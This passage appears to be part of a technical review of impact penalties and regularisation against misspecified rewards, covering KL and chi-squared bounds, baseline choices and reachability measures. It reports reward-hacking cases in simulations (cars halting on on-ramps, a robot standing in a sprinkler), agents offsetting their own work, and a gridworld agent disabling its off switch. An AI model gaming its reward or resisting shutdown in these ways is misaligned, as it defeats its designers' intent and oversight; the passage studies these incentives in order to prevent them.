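Developers of language models often use a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy's action probabilities and those of a base policy. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out which reward errors this guards against. If the penalty has strength $1/\beta$ and the base policy is $\pi_0$, the adversary may lower the reward of each action $a$ in state $s$ by an amount $\Delta r(a,s)$, provided that

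$$\sum_a \pi_0(a|s)\, e^{\beta\, \Delta r(a,s)} \le 1$$

A negative $\Delta r$ is an increase. The adversary can lower the reward of some actions only by raising that of others, and it has more freedom with actions that the base policy rarely takes. For a given policy $\pi$, the worst cut is

$$\Delta r(a,s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)}$$

When a policy always takes one particular action, the worst cut is about $0.7/\beta$ if the base policy takes that action half the time, $4.6/\beta$ if it does so one time in a hundred, and $13.8/\beta$ if it does so one time in a million. If the base policy never takes the action, the cut has no limit.

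Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the game in a small grid where an agent earns 5 for picking up a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the square beside the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving up or down towards the water. A stronger penalty lets the policy withstand larger reward cuts, but it also lowers the return that the penalised objective guarantees.

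### Using the base policy as evidence

All these results require the designer to supply the size of the error. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives it from how well the proxy tracks the ideal reward when an agent behaves in a familiar way, which is easier to estimate.

One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The ideal reward is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. As long as the cars drive roughly as people do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. An agent that optimises the proxy stops its cars on the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the drivers behind the stopped cars wait indefinitely. People hardly ever stop there, so the correlation seen in human driving gives no information about what happens when cars do.

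Laidlaw and colleagues require the proxy to have a positive correlation, $\rho$, with the ideal reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. They say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less ideal reward than the base policy. Their main theorem puts a limit on this. Let $G$ and $\hat G$ now be a policy's gains over the base policy in ideal and proxy reward, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Then

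$$G \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\hat G - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_0(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)}$$

where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_0$ are the occupancy measures of the new policy and the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, is large when the new policy spends much of its time on things that the base policy rarely does.

Apart from the factor $1/\rho$, this has the same form as the bound for impact penalties. The square root of $\chi^2$ is the deviation, and $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ takes the place of $k$. Here the correlation implies that the proxy's error grows no faster than the deviation, which had to be assumed in the earlier argument.

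The proof starts by putting both rewards in standard units and subtracting $\rho$ times the ideal reward from the proxy. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance $1-\rho^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change in how an agent spends its time can shift the mean of any quantity by at most that quantity's standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The remainder can therefore account for at most $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}$ of the proxy gain, and anything beyond that must come from a gain in ideal reward.

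Suppose the correlation is 0.8, so the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.6. A policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation with a $\chi^2$ of 1 has a true gain of at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or half a standard deviation. If the $\chi^2$ is 4 for the same proxy gain, the bound is −0.25, so the policy may have done harm.

The base policy scores zero on the bound, as doing nothing did before, so an agent that maximises the bound never does worse than the base policy. It may not do better, though. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for any correlation between 0 and 1 there is a problem in which some policy improves both rewards using only familiar actions, yet the bound never rises above zero. The guaranteed gain is also small when the correlation is weak. It can reach half a standard deviation per unit of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ at a correlation of 0.8, but only about 0.15 at 0.3.

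### Why states matter as well as actions

The usual KL penalty compares action probabilities, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty of this kind can give the same guarantee. In the problem they construct, the base policy has a small chance at each step of moving permanently from a good state to a bad one, and the proxy ranks the bad state above the good one. With a discount factor of 0.99, that chance can be 1%. A new policy that doubles it to 2% barely changes the action probabilities, but it raises the share of time spent in the bad state from a half to two-thirds. A penalty on occupancy measures reflects this change because it depends on which states the agent reaches.

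The choice of $\chi^2$ over the KL divergence matters for rare events. Suppose the new policy spends 1% of its time on something that takes up 0.001% of the base policy's time. This adds about 10 to the $\chi^2$ divergence between the occupancy measures but only about 0.07 to the KL divergence.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared these penalties in five settings. In the glucose task, a policy gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The ideal reward measures the patients' health, while the proxy puts most weight on the cost of insulin. In the pandemic task, a policy sets lockdown rules and the proxy leaves out their political cost. The tomato task has a robot that waters plants, and its proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the plants appear watered. The table shows the median ideal reward over five training runs, with $\chi^2$ applied to states and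 actions together:

| Task | Proxy alone | Base policy | Proxy with occupancy penalty | Trained on ideal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.3 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| Pandemic | −29.6 | −12.3 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Tomatoes | 2.4 | 5.9 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

Optimising the proxy alone did worse than the base policy every time. In the glucose task, the occupancy penalty closed about 86% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the ideal reward, but in the pandemic task it closed only about a tenth. The $\chi^2$ penalty on actions scored −74.8 thousand in the glucose task, slightly worse than the base policy, because giving a little less insulin at each step eventually takes a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

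The fifth setting was a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one standing in for the ideal reward. The model gives only one answer per episode, so penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent. Without a penalty, the score fell from 16.4 to 9.2. With the usual KL penalty it rose to 16.8, and with a $\chi^2$ penalty it rose to 16.9.

These figures are favourable because they come from each method's best penalty strength, as judged by the ideal reward. A designer who could measure the ideal reward that well would need a penalty less. The experiments show that a good strength exists in these tasks, but not that a designer would find it.

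### The worst reward that fits the correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, combine the correlation assumption with the adversary. They consider every reward that has the required correlation with the proxy under the base policy, and they train the agent against the worst one. In the same standard units as before, the true gain is at least

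$$G \ge \rho\,\hat G - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \hat G^2}$$

The difference is the $\hat G^2$ under the square root. Laidlaw and colleagues penalise all the change in how the agent spends its time. But part of that change is a shift towards what the proxy favours, and the correlation already determines how that part affects the ideal reward. Liu and colleagues penalise only the rest. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a $\chi^2$ of 1, the whole change is a shift towards what the proxy favours, so the guaranteed gain rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the highest possible value. With a $\chi^2$ of 4, most of the change is not such a shift, and the bound improves only from −0.25 to −0.24.

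They tested their method in the same five settings. For each setting, they tried several correlation values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which can be computed without access to the ideal reward. Their policies had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' and stayed competitive on the ideal reward. The first result is unsurprising because they trained for worst-case return. A more demanding test used 1,000 sampled rewards at each of several correlation levels in the traffic and pandemic tasks. Their main method generally had a higher average and a lower variance in this test, although the differences between methods shrank as the correlation weakened.

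A second version of the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. This rules out many far-fetched rewards, and a designer can see from the worst-case weights which features are easiest to exploit. The advantage faded when the ideal reward depended on a feature absent from training, which is another case of the omission problem.

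The experiments also showed that measured deviation can differ from real deviation in practice. Nobody can compute occupancy measures directly in tasks of this size, so both groups train a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the base policy's. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier work had trained this network too little. The penalised policy still spent time on states and actions that the base policy never visited, where the penalty should have been enormous. Training the discriminator more reduced this substantially.

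They had to leave such cases out of their worst-case scores and report them separately, because the reward in them has no lower limit. They detected none in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but caution that the network may have missed them.

### An inactive base policy

These theorems can't be applied to an ordinary impact penalty by taking "do nothing" as the base policy. Both require the new policy to visit only state-action pairs that the base policy also visits. If the base policy always does nothing, any other action breaks this condition and makes the $\chi^2$ divergence infinite, so the only policy with a guarantee is to do nothing.

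The underlying problem is a lack of evidence, because the correlation describes how the proxy and the ideal reward vary together under the base policy. A robot that never moves never breaks a vase, so its record contains no case in which the two rewards disagree about vases. In a room where nothing else changes, neither reward varies and the correlation is undefined. In a busier room the correlation might be high, but it would only describe changes the robot didn't cause. Laidlaw and colleagues note that, in general, their bound cannot certify an improvement that requires something the base policy never does.

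Letting the base policy act occasionally helps only if it acts often enough. Suppose that acting adds 3 units to the proxy, chance events that the agent doesn't affect give the proxy a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is still 0.8, and the new policy always acts. If the base policy acts half the time, at random, Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees a true gain of about 0.3 standard deviations. If it acts one time in a hundred, $\chi^2$ is 99 and the bound falls to about −3.9, or about −3.4 in Liu and colleagues' version. As the base policy becomes less active, the proxy gain levels off at about 3 standard deviations while the penalty grows without limit.

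There is a partial exception when the rewards depend only on the state, because Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem then also holds for occupancy measures that ignore actions. An agent with an inactive base policy could then act, but only to reach states that sometimes occur when it does nothing. This might let a heater warm a room if the state records only the temperature and the room is sometimes warm anyway. It would not let the robot move a box across a room, because the box stays where it is unless something pushes it.

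A language model is much better suited to these theorems, since it gives every next word at least a tiny probability. Ordinary human conduct can also serve as a base policy for many tasks. The guarantee is then relative to what people usually do, and it is strongest for policies that mostly change how often those usual actions are taken. A designer who instead measures impact from the do-nothing world has to assume a value for $k$, because a record of an idle machine contains no information about the mistakes the proxy would make once the machine acts.

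## What counts as doing nothing

A designer has to define the do-nothing world before measuring deviation from it. Researchers have proposed several definitions, some of which give the agent a reason to cause harm that it would not have caused without a penalty.

### Four baselines

Let $s_0$ be the starting state, $s_t$ the actual state at step $t$, and $I(s)$ the state that follows $s$ if the agent does nothing for one step. If chance plays no part, the three baselines that researchers usually test are:

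| Baseline | State at step $t$ | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | $s_0$ | The world as the agent found it |
| Inaction | $I^t(s_0)$ | The world if the agent had done nothing for all $t$ steps |
| Stepwise inaction | $I(s_{t-1})$ | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action |

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise version. Its premise is that people and natural processes keep readjusting to what the agent does, so the latest state is a fair starting point. If a robot puts down a box and people learn to walk around it, the box becomes part of the baseline.

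Armstrong and Levinstein use a fourth baseline, the world in which the AI never turned on. As in Armstrong's paperclip example, the penalty compares two futures separated by a chance event, here whether the AI's start-up signal fails.

A world where the AI is never switched on differs from one where it runs but does nothing, because an idle machine can still affect people who see it. Armstrong and Levinstein would seal the AI in a box so that nobody could tell whether it was running, and any difference between the two futures would come from its decisions. They also note that if the signal to switch it on failed, the designers would probably try again, so the world meant to lack the AI would soon contain it. They leave the details of a fix to other work.

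### Interference with other people's changes

The starting-state baseline penalises the agent for everything that changes, including the hands of a clock, so the agent has a reason to stop any change it can.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid that represents a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, who eats it. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. With the starting-state baseline, the agent took the customer's food under two of the three kinds of deviation measure. The third measures only whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. In this grid it never could, so the penalty was always at its maximum and gave the agent no reason to interfere. With either inaction baseline, the agent left the sushi alone, because the customer would have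 eaten it anyway.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) later formally defined an incentive to interfere. An agent has this incentive if it can do better than by following the baseline policy when the task reward is removed and only the term for side effects remains.

Krakovna and colleagues' simplest example has two states. The world moves from the first to the second by default and can't go back, but the agent can hold it in the first. Suppose the agent earns a bonus for each future task it could still carry out. With a discount factor of 0.99, it will hold the world in the first state unless a future task set in the second state is at least 100 times as likely as one set in the first. To fix this, they give credit for a future task only to the extent that the agent could also have achieved it under the baseline policy. They prove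 that this removes the incentive to block default changes in deterministic environments.

In their version of the sushi grid, the agent interfered in every episode without a baseline and in none with one. When a small neural network estimated the bonus, the baseline cut the rate from 0.64 interferences per episode to 0.05. The agent estimated its baseline from what happened when it did nothing, and assumed that nothing would change in states where it had never done nothing.

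### Undoing its own good work

Full inaction has a different fault as a baseline, because it can encourage the agent to undo its own work. Suppose a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break when it falls off the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. Once it has collected the reward, the agent can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

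Suppose the agent loses 2 points for each step on which the vase's fate differs from the baseline, and 18 steps remain after the rescue. If the agent keeps the vase safe, it ends with 50 − 36 = 14. If it puts the vase back and the difference lasts only three steps, it ends with 50 − 6 = 44. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent loses the 2 points only once, when it acts, so it ends with 48 after a rescue. Putting the vase back would be a second deviation and would reduce the total to 46, so the agent leaves the vase where it is.

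Both research groups ran a version of this test, and Turner and colleagues also tested for interference with a pallet moving towards a person. The results by baseline were:

| Test | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi (Krakovna) | Takes the food under two of three kinds of measure | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Pallet (Turner) | Blocks it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
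| Rescued vase (Krakovna) | Keeps it safe | Puts it back under five of eight measures | Keeps it safe |
| Rescued vase (Turner) | Keeps it safe | Puts it back | Keeps it safe |

In two of the three other cases in Krakovna and colleagues' vase test, the measure penalised only irreversible losses. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent had no penalty to offset. In the last case, the agent offset the penalty only some of the time, probably because its training had not converged.

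These are toy grids, so they show that an incentive exists but not how often it would matter. The failures are still informative because Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty strengths from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that best satisfied the designers' real preferences, which the agent could not see. The penalty caused the failure on the vase test, where an agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1 and the penalised agents that put the vase back scored 0.

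### Harm already on its way

The stepwise baseline passes all of these tests, but its simple form misses delayed harm. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, one step later the vase is falling and will break whatever the agent does. When it shatters, the baseline also contains a broken vase, so the penalty doesn't count the breakage.

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which uses a model of the world to simulate two futures in which the agent stays idle, one starting from the actual state and one from the baseline state. The vase shatters in the first and stays whole in the second, so the agent receives the penalty when it lets go. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later moment. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later moment and give less weight to distant ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, a permanent difference that begins after ten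 steps counts about 90% as much as one that begins immediately.

Rollouts can change what an agent does. In another of Turner and colleagues' grids, the agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch. Suppose the deviation measure tracks how long the agent can stay on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 250, and waiting one step is worth 249 because the agent can still disable it on the next step, so the penalty for disabling it is only 1. If the agent stays idle throughout a rollout, it is shut down, and comparing against that outcome raises the penalty to about 250. The agent without rollouts disabled the switch, while the agent with nine-step rollouts allowed the shutdown.

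The agent may still let some delayed harm happen. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shops. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout predicts this, so the agent incurs the penalty for a broken vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. The broken vase is now the default outcome, and the agent has no reason to prevent it. Under a measure that counts every difference from the default, closing the door would even add a second penalty, because the vase would survive. With full inaction as the baseline, the vase in the baseline is whole, so the agent does better by closing the door.

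Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, gives a more alarming case in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020). An agent accelerates a car, which will then keep a steady speed unless the agent intervenes. Ahead are a red light and a pedestrian. The agent incurs the penalty for hitting the pedestrian when it accelerates, and after that the collision is the default outcome. Driving on adds no further penalty, while stopping would probably incur one.

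The rollout also depends on what the model assumes the agent will do next. If it assumes inaction, an agent that jumps can't count on landing properly. Lindner and colleagues suggest assuming the agent follows its current policy instead.

Naiff and Goel discuss a compromise in which the agent commits to a plan covering a fixed number of steps and compares it with inaction over the same period. This gives the agent a reason to prevent harm from its own actions during that period, for example by closing a door it has opened, without giving it a reason to reverse changes from long ago. Reversing those could do serious harm because people may have made decisions that depend on them. The plan still incurs no penalty for harm that appears after the period ends.

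### When doing nothing is dangerous

The red-light example assumes a straight road, where the car keeps going if the agent does nothing. On a winding road, the car would crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving on such a road would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash in the stepwise baseline would have spilled it anyway. A measure that counts every difference from the baseline would also penalise steering, because steering prevents the crash.

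Lindner and colleagues note that full inaction can fail too. If the agent takes over from a human driver on a motorway, the car is already moving, so doing nothing could cause a crash. They conclude that impact penalties can't be used for tasks that need continuous control until someone designs a safe baseline for such tasks.

A system that people already rely on poses a similar problem. An agent might have balanced an energy grid for five years, during which the operator closed its old control room. If the agent stops now, the power may go out. If it had never acted, the control room would still be staffed, but returning to that world would mean undoing five years of other people's decisions. Neither stopping now nor never having acted is a sensible baseline for judging what the agent should do next.

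In reply to such worries, Krakovna and colleagues argue that a baseline describes what happens by default and shouldn't be expected to be safe. Bad things may happen when an agent does nothing, but the agent didn't cause them, so they aren't its side effects. The baseline filters them out so that the agent has no reason to interfere. Vika similarly argues that if nobody deploys an agent and someone dies in the meantime, the death isn't part of the agent's impact.

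This is a reasonable account of responsibility, at least for an agent that has not yet taken control. It is less convincing when the agent itself accelerated the car. It also doesn't help hedge against a wrong reward, because a guarantee of doing no worse than the baseline is worth very little if the baseline is a car crash, whoever is to blame.

### A safe default in place of inaction

An alternative is to compare the agent with a policy that does something sensible. For the winding road, Krakovna and colleagues suggest a policy of following the road, but add that such a policy is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could write one, although this takes time and isn't always feasible. In a discussion of Vika's post, Alex Turner proposed training a simpler policy to represent normal behaviour. The penalised agent would then try to improve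 on that policy without straying far from it.

Recent methods leave the designer to choose what counts as doing nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* assumes that the designer has named a baseline action, and *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* lets the reference action come from a baseline policy. Another possible default is handing control to a person. Marklund and colleagues mention a 2021 proposal by Kosoy to judge an agent's performance against the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human. A designer could also measure deviation from that policy of always delegating.

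The most concrete proposal comes from insurance. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, wants every consequential action by a software agent to carry a charge for risk. Each action has a safe default that keeps the same intent but commits the agent to as little as possible. For sending an email, the default is saving a draft. For paying an invoice, it is preparing the payment for someone to approve, and for deleting a database table, it is logging the proposed deletion. The charge, or toll, is

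$$\text{risk if the agent acts} - \text{risk if it takes the safe default}$$

Chen calculates both risks on the assumption that the agent follows the same fixed policy afterwards, which avoids the problem of the agent that jumps and can't land. The contract fixes the defaults in advance, so an operator can't look at the tolls and then pick the default with the lowest one.

The toll depends heavily on the default. Suppose that paying an invoice automatically carries a risk of 100, because the invoice might be fraudulent. If the contract sets the default as preparing a draft payment, which carries a risk of 10, the toll is 90. If the default is instead to leave the invoice unpaid, which carries a risk of 60 because of late fees, the toll for the same payment is 40. Chen accepts that the toll has no single value until the parties have fixed the default and the other elements of the calculation.

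Leaving a draft is a good default when a delay does little harm and somebody will read the draft. An email warning of a gas leak does no good if it stays in a drafts folder. This kind of default suits office software better than cars or power grids, which may have no harmless way to pause.

Using a safe policy as the default, instead of an idle machine, departs from the original idea of an impact penalty. A designer can define an idle machine without knowing much about what people want, but defining a safe policy requires some of the knowledge that was missing from the reward function.

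### When any action changes everything

Even with a harmless default, small actions can have large unintended effects. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits and, partly because of this, votes for Alice rather than Bob, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein think this should count as low impact, since many other trivial events could have swung the election. But a direct comparison of the two futures would count it as very high impact.

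The weather is similarly sensitive to small disturbances. Lindner and colleagues explain that a strong penalty there prevents the agent from acting at all, since everything it does changes the future. A weaker penalty lets it act but may not distinguish an altered weather pattern from a real side effect. The problem grows as agents get better at prediction, because they can foresee more of the consequences of each action. It matters most when ordinary actions such as moving have chaotic effects. If only unusual actions such as firing a weapon have them, a penalty that discourages those actions does little harm.

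One response is to describe the world more coarsely. For example, an agent that forecasts demand for an online shop doesn't need to model each customer. But small actions can also change coarse features, including the weather. Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced agent may need to refine its description of the world to predict well.

Lindner and colleagues take another response from Armstrong and Levinstein, which is to compare probabilities instead of particular futures. Suppose the chance of rain on a given day next year is 30% whether or not the agent acts, but any action changes which days are wet. If the futures with and without the action are effectively independent, they will differ on whether it rains that day 42% of the time. The probability of rain is the same in both, so comparing probabilities shows no impact. Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that used this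 idea when they wrote.

Armstrong and Levinstein's approach would work best for agents that can't predict much. An agent that could trace how apricots at breakfast affect the election would give Alice very different chances of winning depending on whether they were eaten. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an AI's limitations make their approach easier, which is awkward for a safeguard meant for very capable systems.

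Comparing probabilities averages over chance events, which helps with chaos but can bring back interference. Krakovna and colleagues consider a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should neither stop the person nor break the vase itself. But if it always kept the person out and broke the vase at random 10% of the time, the probability of a broken vase would not change. To rule this out, they want to compare the agent's effects with what would have happened on that particular occasion. In a simulation, this means running the baseline with the same random numbers. They don't know how to do this outside a simulation.

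### Whether one baseline can meet every demand

The vase and door examples conflict in a similar way. Putting the rescued vase back on the belt and closing the door would both undo the agent's own action, but the agent should do only the second. Full inaction encourages it to do both, while stepwise inaction doesn't encourage either. Krakovna and colleagues say the difference lies in the purpose of the task. The agent takes the vase off the belt to save it, whereas the draught is only a by-product of going to the shops.

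A baseline that ignores the task can't make this distinction. Suppose the owner put the vase on the belt to dispose of it, and the agent's job is to clean the patch of belt underneath. The agent should lift the vase, clean the belt and put the vase back. The vase moves just as it did in the rescue, but here those movements are right, so the agent needs information from outside the baseline to tell the two cases apart.

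Vika proposes using the task reward to keep the agent from undoing its work. The baseline would be full inaction, and the designer would reward every step on which the task remains done, instead of giving a single reward when the agent completes it. In the earlier example, where a rescued vase incurs a penalty of 2 per step, a reward of 3 for each step the vase is off the belt would be enough to make the agent leave it there. Vika argues that designers can reasonably be expected to say what the agent should achieve, even if they can't list everything it should avoid.

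Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects of the finished state. Many tasks have no finished state, because the agent earns reward as it goes. And an agent that keeps earning reward after the job is done has a reason to avoid being switched off.

Vika's second option uses full inaction but restarts it from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. This handles both the rescued vase and the door if rewards are rare and come only for real progress. It can fail in the cleaning example if the reward arrives as soon as the belt is clean, because the lifted vase then becomes part of the new baseline and the agent has no reason to put it back.

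Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would leave alone anything that follows from the goal state and could undo its other effects. This requires a reliable graph and a task with a definite goal, and they leave open how to extend the approach to other tasks.

All three proposals rely on the designer for information about the task, but the penalty was supposed to guard against errors in that designer's proxy reward. The penalty therefore offers less protection when that reward is wrong about the task.

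None of these baselines meets every reasonable demand, so a designer has to choose one to suit the job. Full inaction suits a robot that starts idle and runs a short errand among people, because the baseline has little time to go out of date and the robot should usually tidy up after itself. A system that has run a power grid for years needs someone to design a default that would be acceptable today.

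## How deviation from the do-nothing world is measured

After choosing a baseline, a designer still needs a number for how far the world has moved from it. The argument for the penalty depends on the assumption that the proxy's error grows no faster than this number.

### Raw distance between states

The most literal measure goes through every variable in the description of the world and adds up the differences between the actual state $s$ and the baseline $b$:

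$$d(s,b) = \sum_i |s_i - b_i|$$

If the variables describe atoms, the penalty can't reliably separate harmful changes from harmless ones. Airing a room of 50 cubic metres replaces about 60 kilograms of air, which by mass is nearly as large a change as removing an adult from the room. The atoms of a pedestrian who has just died are almost where they would be if the pedestrian had fainted. A penalty strong enough to prevent the death would also stop the agent from opening a window.

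Armstrong and Levinstein regard this as the fundamental challenge for low impact. Whatever an AI does, particles end up in different places, and the differences compound over time. They want to limit important impact, but physics provides no way to distinguish important changes from unimportant ones.

Describing the world in terms of larger objects doesn't solve the problem. Naiff and Goel retell an argument that Armstrong made in 2021, in which an AI realises that its actions have put the Earth slightly off balance, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human would count as trivial by comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced.

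Raw distance also doesn't measure whether anyone can undo a change. If the agent pushes a box one square, the distance is the same whether the box ends up on open floor or in a corner, but nobody can get it back out of the corner.

### Features chosen in advance

Armstrong and Levinstein's first remedy is to describe the world by a very long list of chosen features, which they call "twenty billion questions". Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The features should be so many and so varied that an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of them. If $X$ is the event that the AI is switched on and $V$ is the list of feature values, the penalty is

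$$\max_v \big|P(V=v \mid X) - P(V=v \mid \neg X)\big|$$

Suppose the only feature is whether the stock exchange falls, stays level or rises, with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30% if the AI is off. If switching it on changes these to 31%, 40% and 29%, the penalty is 0.01. If the AI takes over the exchange and makes it rise for certain, the penalty is 0.7.

The AI only estimates how likely each combination of features is, so nobody has to measure them. Their definitions can be crude. For example, a stock exchange's closing numbers could be defined as the signal on a particular wire, whatever that signal would mean if the exchange didn't exist. But the designer has to leave out anything tied directly to the AI being on, such as the AI's electricity use.

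The formula works less well when the list of features is long. If thirty features are each as unpredictable as a coin toss, every combination has a probability of about one in a billion. When the AI fixes one feature, half of the combinations become impossible and the rest become twice as likely. No probability changes by more than one in a billion, so the penalty is negligible. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for softer versions of the formula, and adding up all the changes would give 1 out of a possible 2. Naiff and Goel's version takes the expected value of the largest change in any single feature. It would register the fixed feature, but because it compares particular futures instead of probabilities, it would also register differences in the weather.

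This measure counts changes in both directions, so cleaner air is penalized as much as dirtier air. It registers power only when gaining or using it changes a feature on the list. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an AI in control of the world could set every feature to any value. The list therefore has to include features that the AI would change before it gained that control.

Their other idea is to ask whether anyone could later tell that the AI had been on. If no trace remains of someone who may have lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal observer who examines the world, say, 50 years later. The observer sees a random share $\rho$ of the evidence, written $g^\rho$, and the measure is the smallest share that makes one answer look ten times as likely as the other:

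$$\rho^* = \min\left\{\rho : \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{P(g^\rho \mid X)}{P(g^\rho \mid \neg X)}\right] > 10 \;\text{ or }\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{P(g^\rho \mid \neg X)}{P(g^\rho \mid X)}\right] > 10\right\}$$

A small $\rho^*$ means a large impact, so the penalty has to rise as $\rho^*$ falls. The paper sets the penalty equal to $\rho^*$, which would encourage the AI to have a large impact. A penalty of $1-\rho^*$ would have the intended effect.

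Suppose each trace the AI leaves doubles the odds that it was on, so four traces are enough for the observer. Leaving aside the averaging over chance, the observer needs about 80% of the evidence if the AI leaves five traces, but only 0.1% if it leaves 4,000.

Detectability also treats good and bad effects alike. An AI that took over the world would leave traces everywhere, but smaller harms are harder to detect. One more road death in a large city would be weak evidence that an AI was on, whereas a cure for a rare disease might be overwhelming evidence.

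### Counting what the agent can still reach

Measures based on reachability ask what the agent has made impossible. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. If the quickest route takes two steps and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the reachability is 0.81. If there is no route, it is 0.

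The simplest such measure is unreachability, $1 - R(s;b)$, which is how hard it is to get back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. An agent that has broken one vase can therefore break more without increasing the measured deviation.

Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, looks at every state and averages the losses:

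$$d_{RR}(s;b) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(b;x) - R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

Here $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of possible states. Suppose a room contains two vases, each whole or broken, so there are four possible states. With $\gamma = 1$, all four are reachable from the baseline, where both vases are whole. If the agent breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is whole, so the deviation is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one state, and the deviation is 0.75.

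They tested this on a small grid in which a box blocks the way to the goal. The short route pushes the box into a corner, and a slightly longer one pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it. Either way, the agent can't restore the starting state, because it ends up on the other side of the box. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 runs. On a scale where 1 is the best possible performance, agents with the unreachability penalty scored 0 and agents with relative reachability scored close to 1, whichever baseline they used.

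Relative reachability still understates the size of larger disasters. In the vase example, each further broken vase adds half as much to the measured impact as the one before, so the first adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001. Breaking a hundred vases therefore measures as only twice as bad as breaking one. If each vase is worth one unit of ideal reward and the proxy ignores vases, a penalty strength of 2 covers the loss of one vase, but covering the loss of a hundred takes a strength of 100.

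The formula counts only losses, since the maximum with zero discards any state that becomes easier to reach. It doesn't penalize an agent for acquiring keys, money or computing power, so relative reachability in this form doesn't discourage power-seeking. Designers can count gains as well by replacing the maximum with an absolute value.

The formula also compares states one by one, whereas empowerment, an older measure, gives a single figure for how much control an agent has over its future. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if the agent replaced the customer's sushi with a vase, its empowerment might not change, in which case a penalty on lost empowerment would miss the loss of the sushi.

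### Measuring what the agent could achieve

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the penalty depends on how much each action changes the agent's ability to earn them. In Turner and colleagues' gridworld version, the penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

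where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for a step. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the highest discounted return the agent could earn on auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and devoted itself to that goal from then on. The agent never actually pursues these goals.

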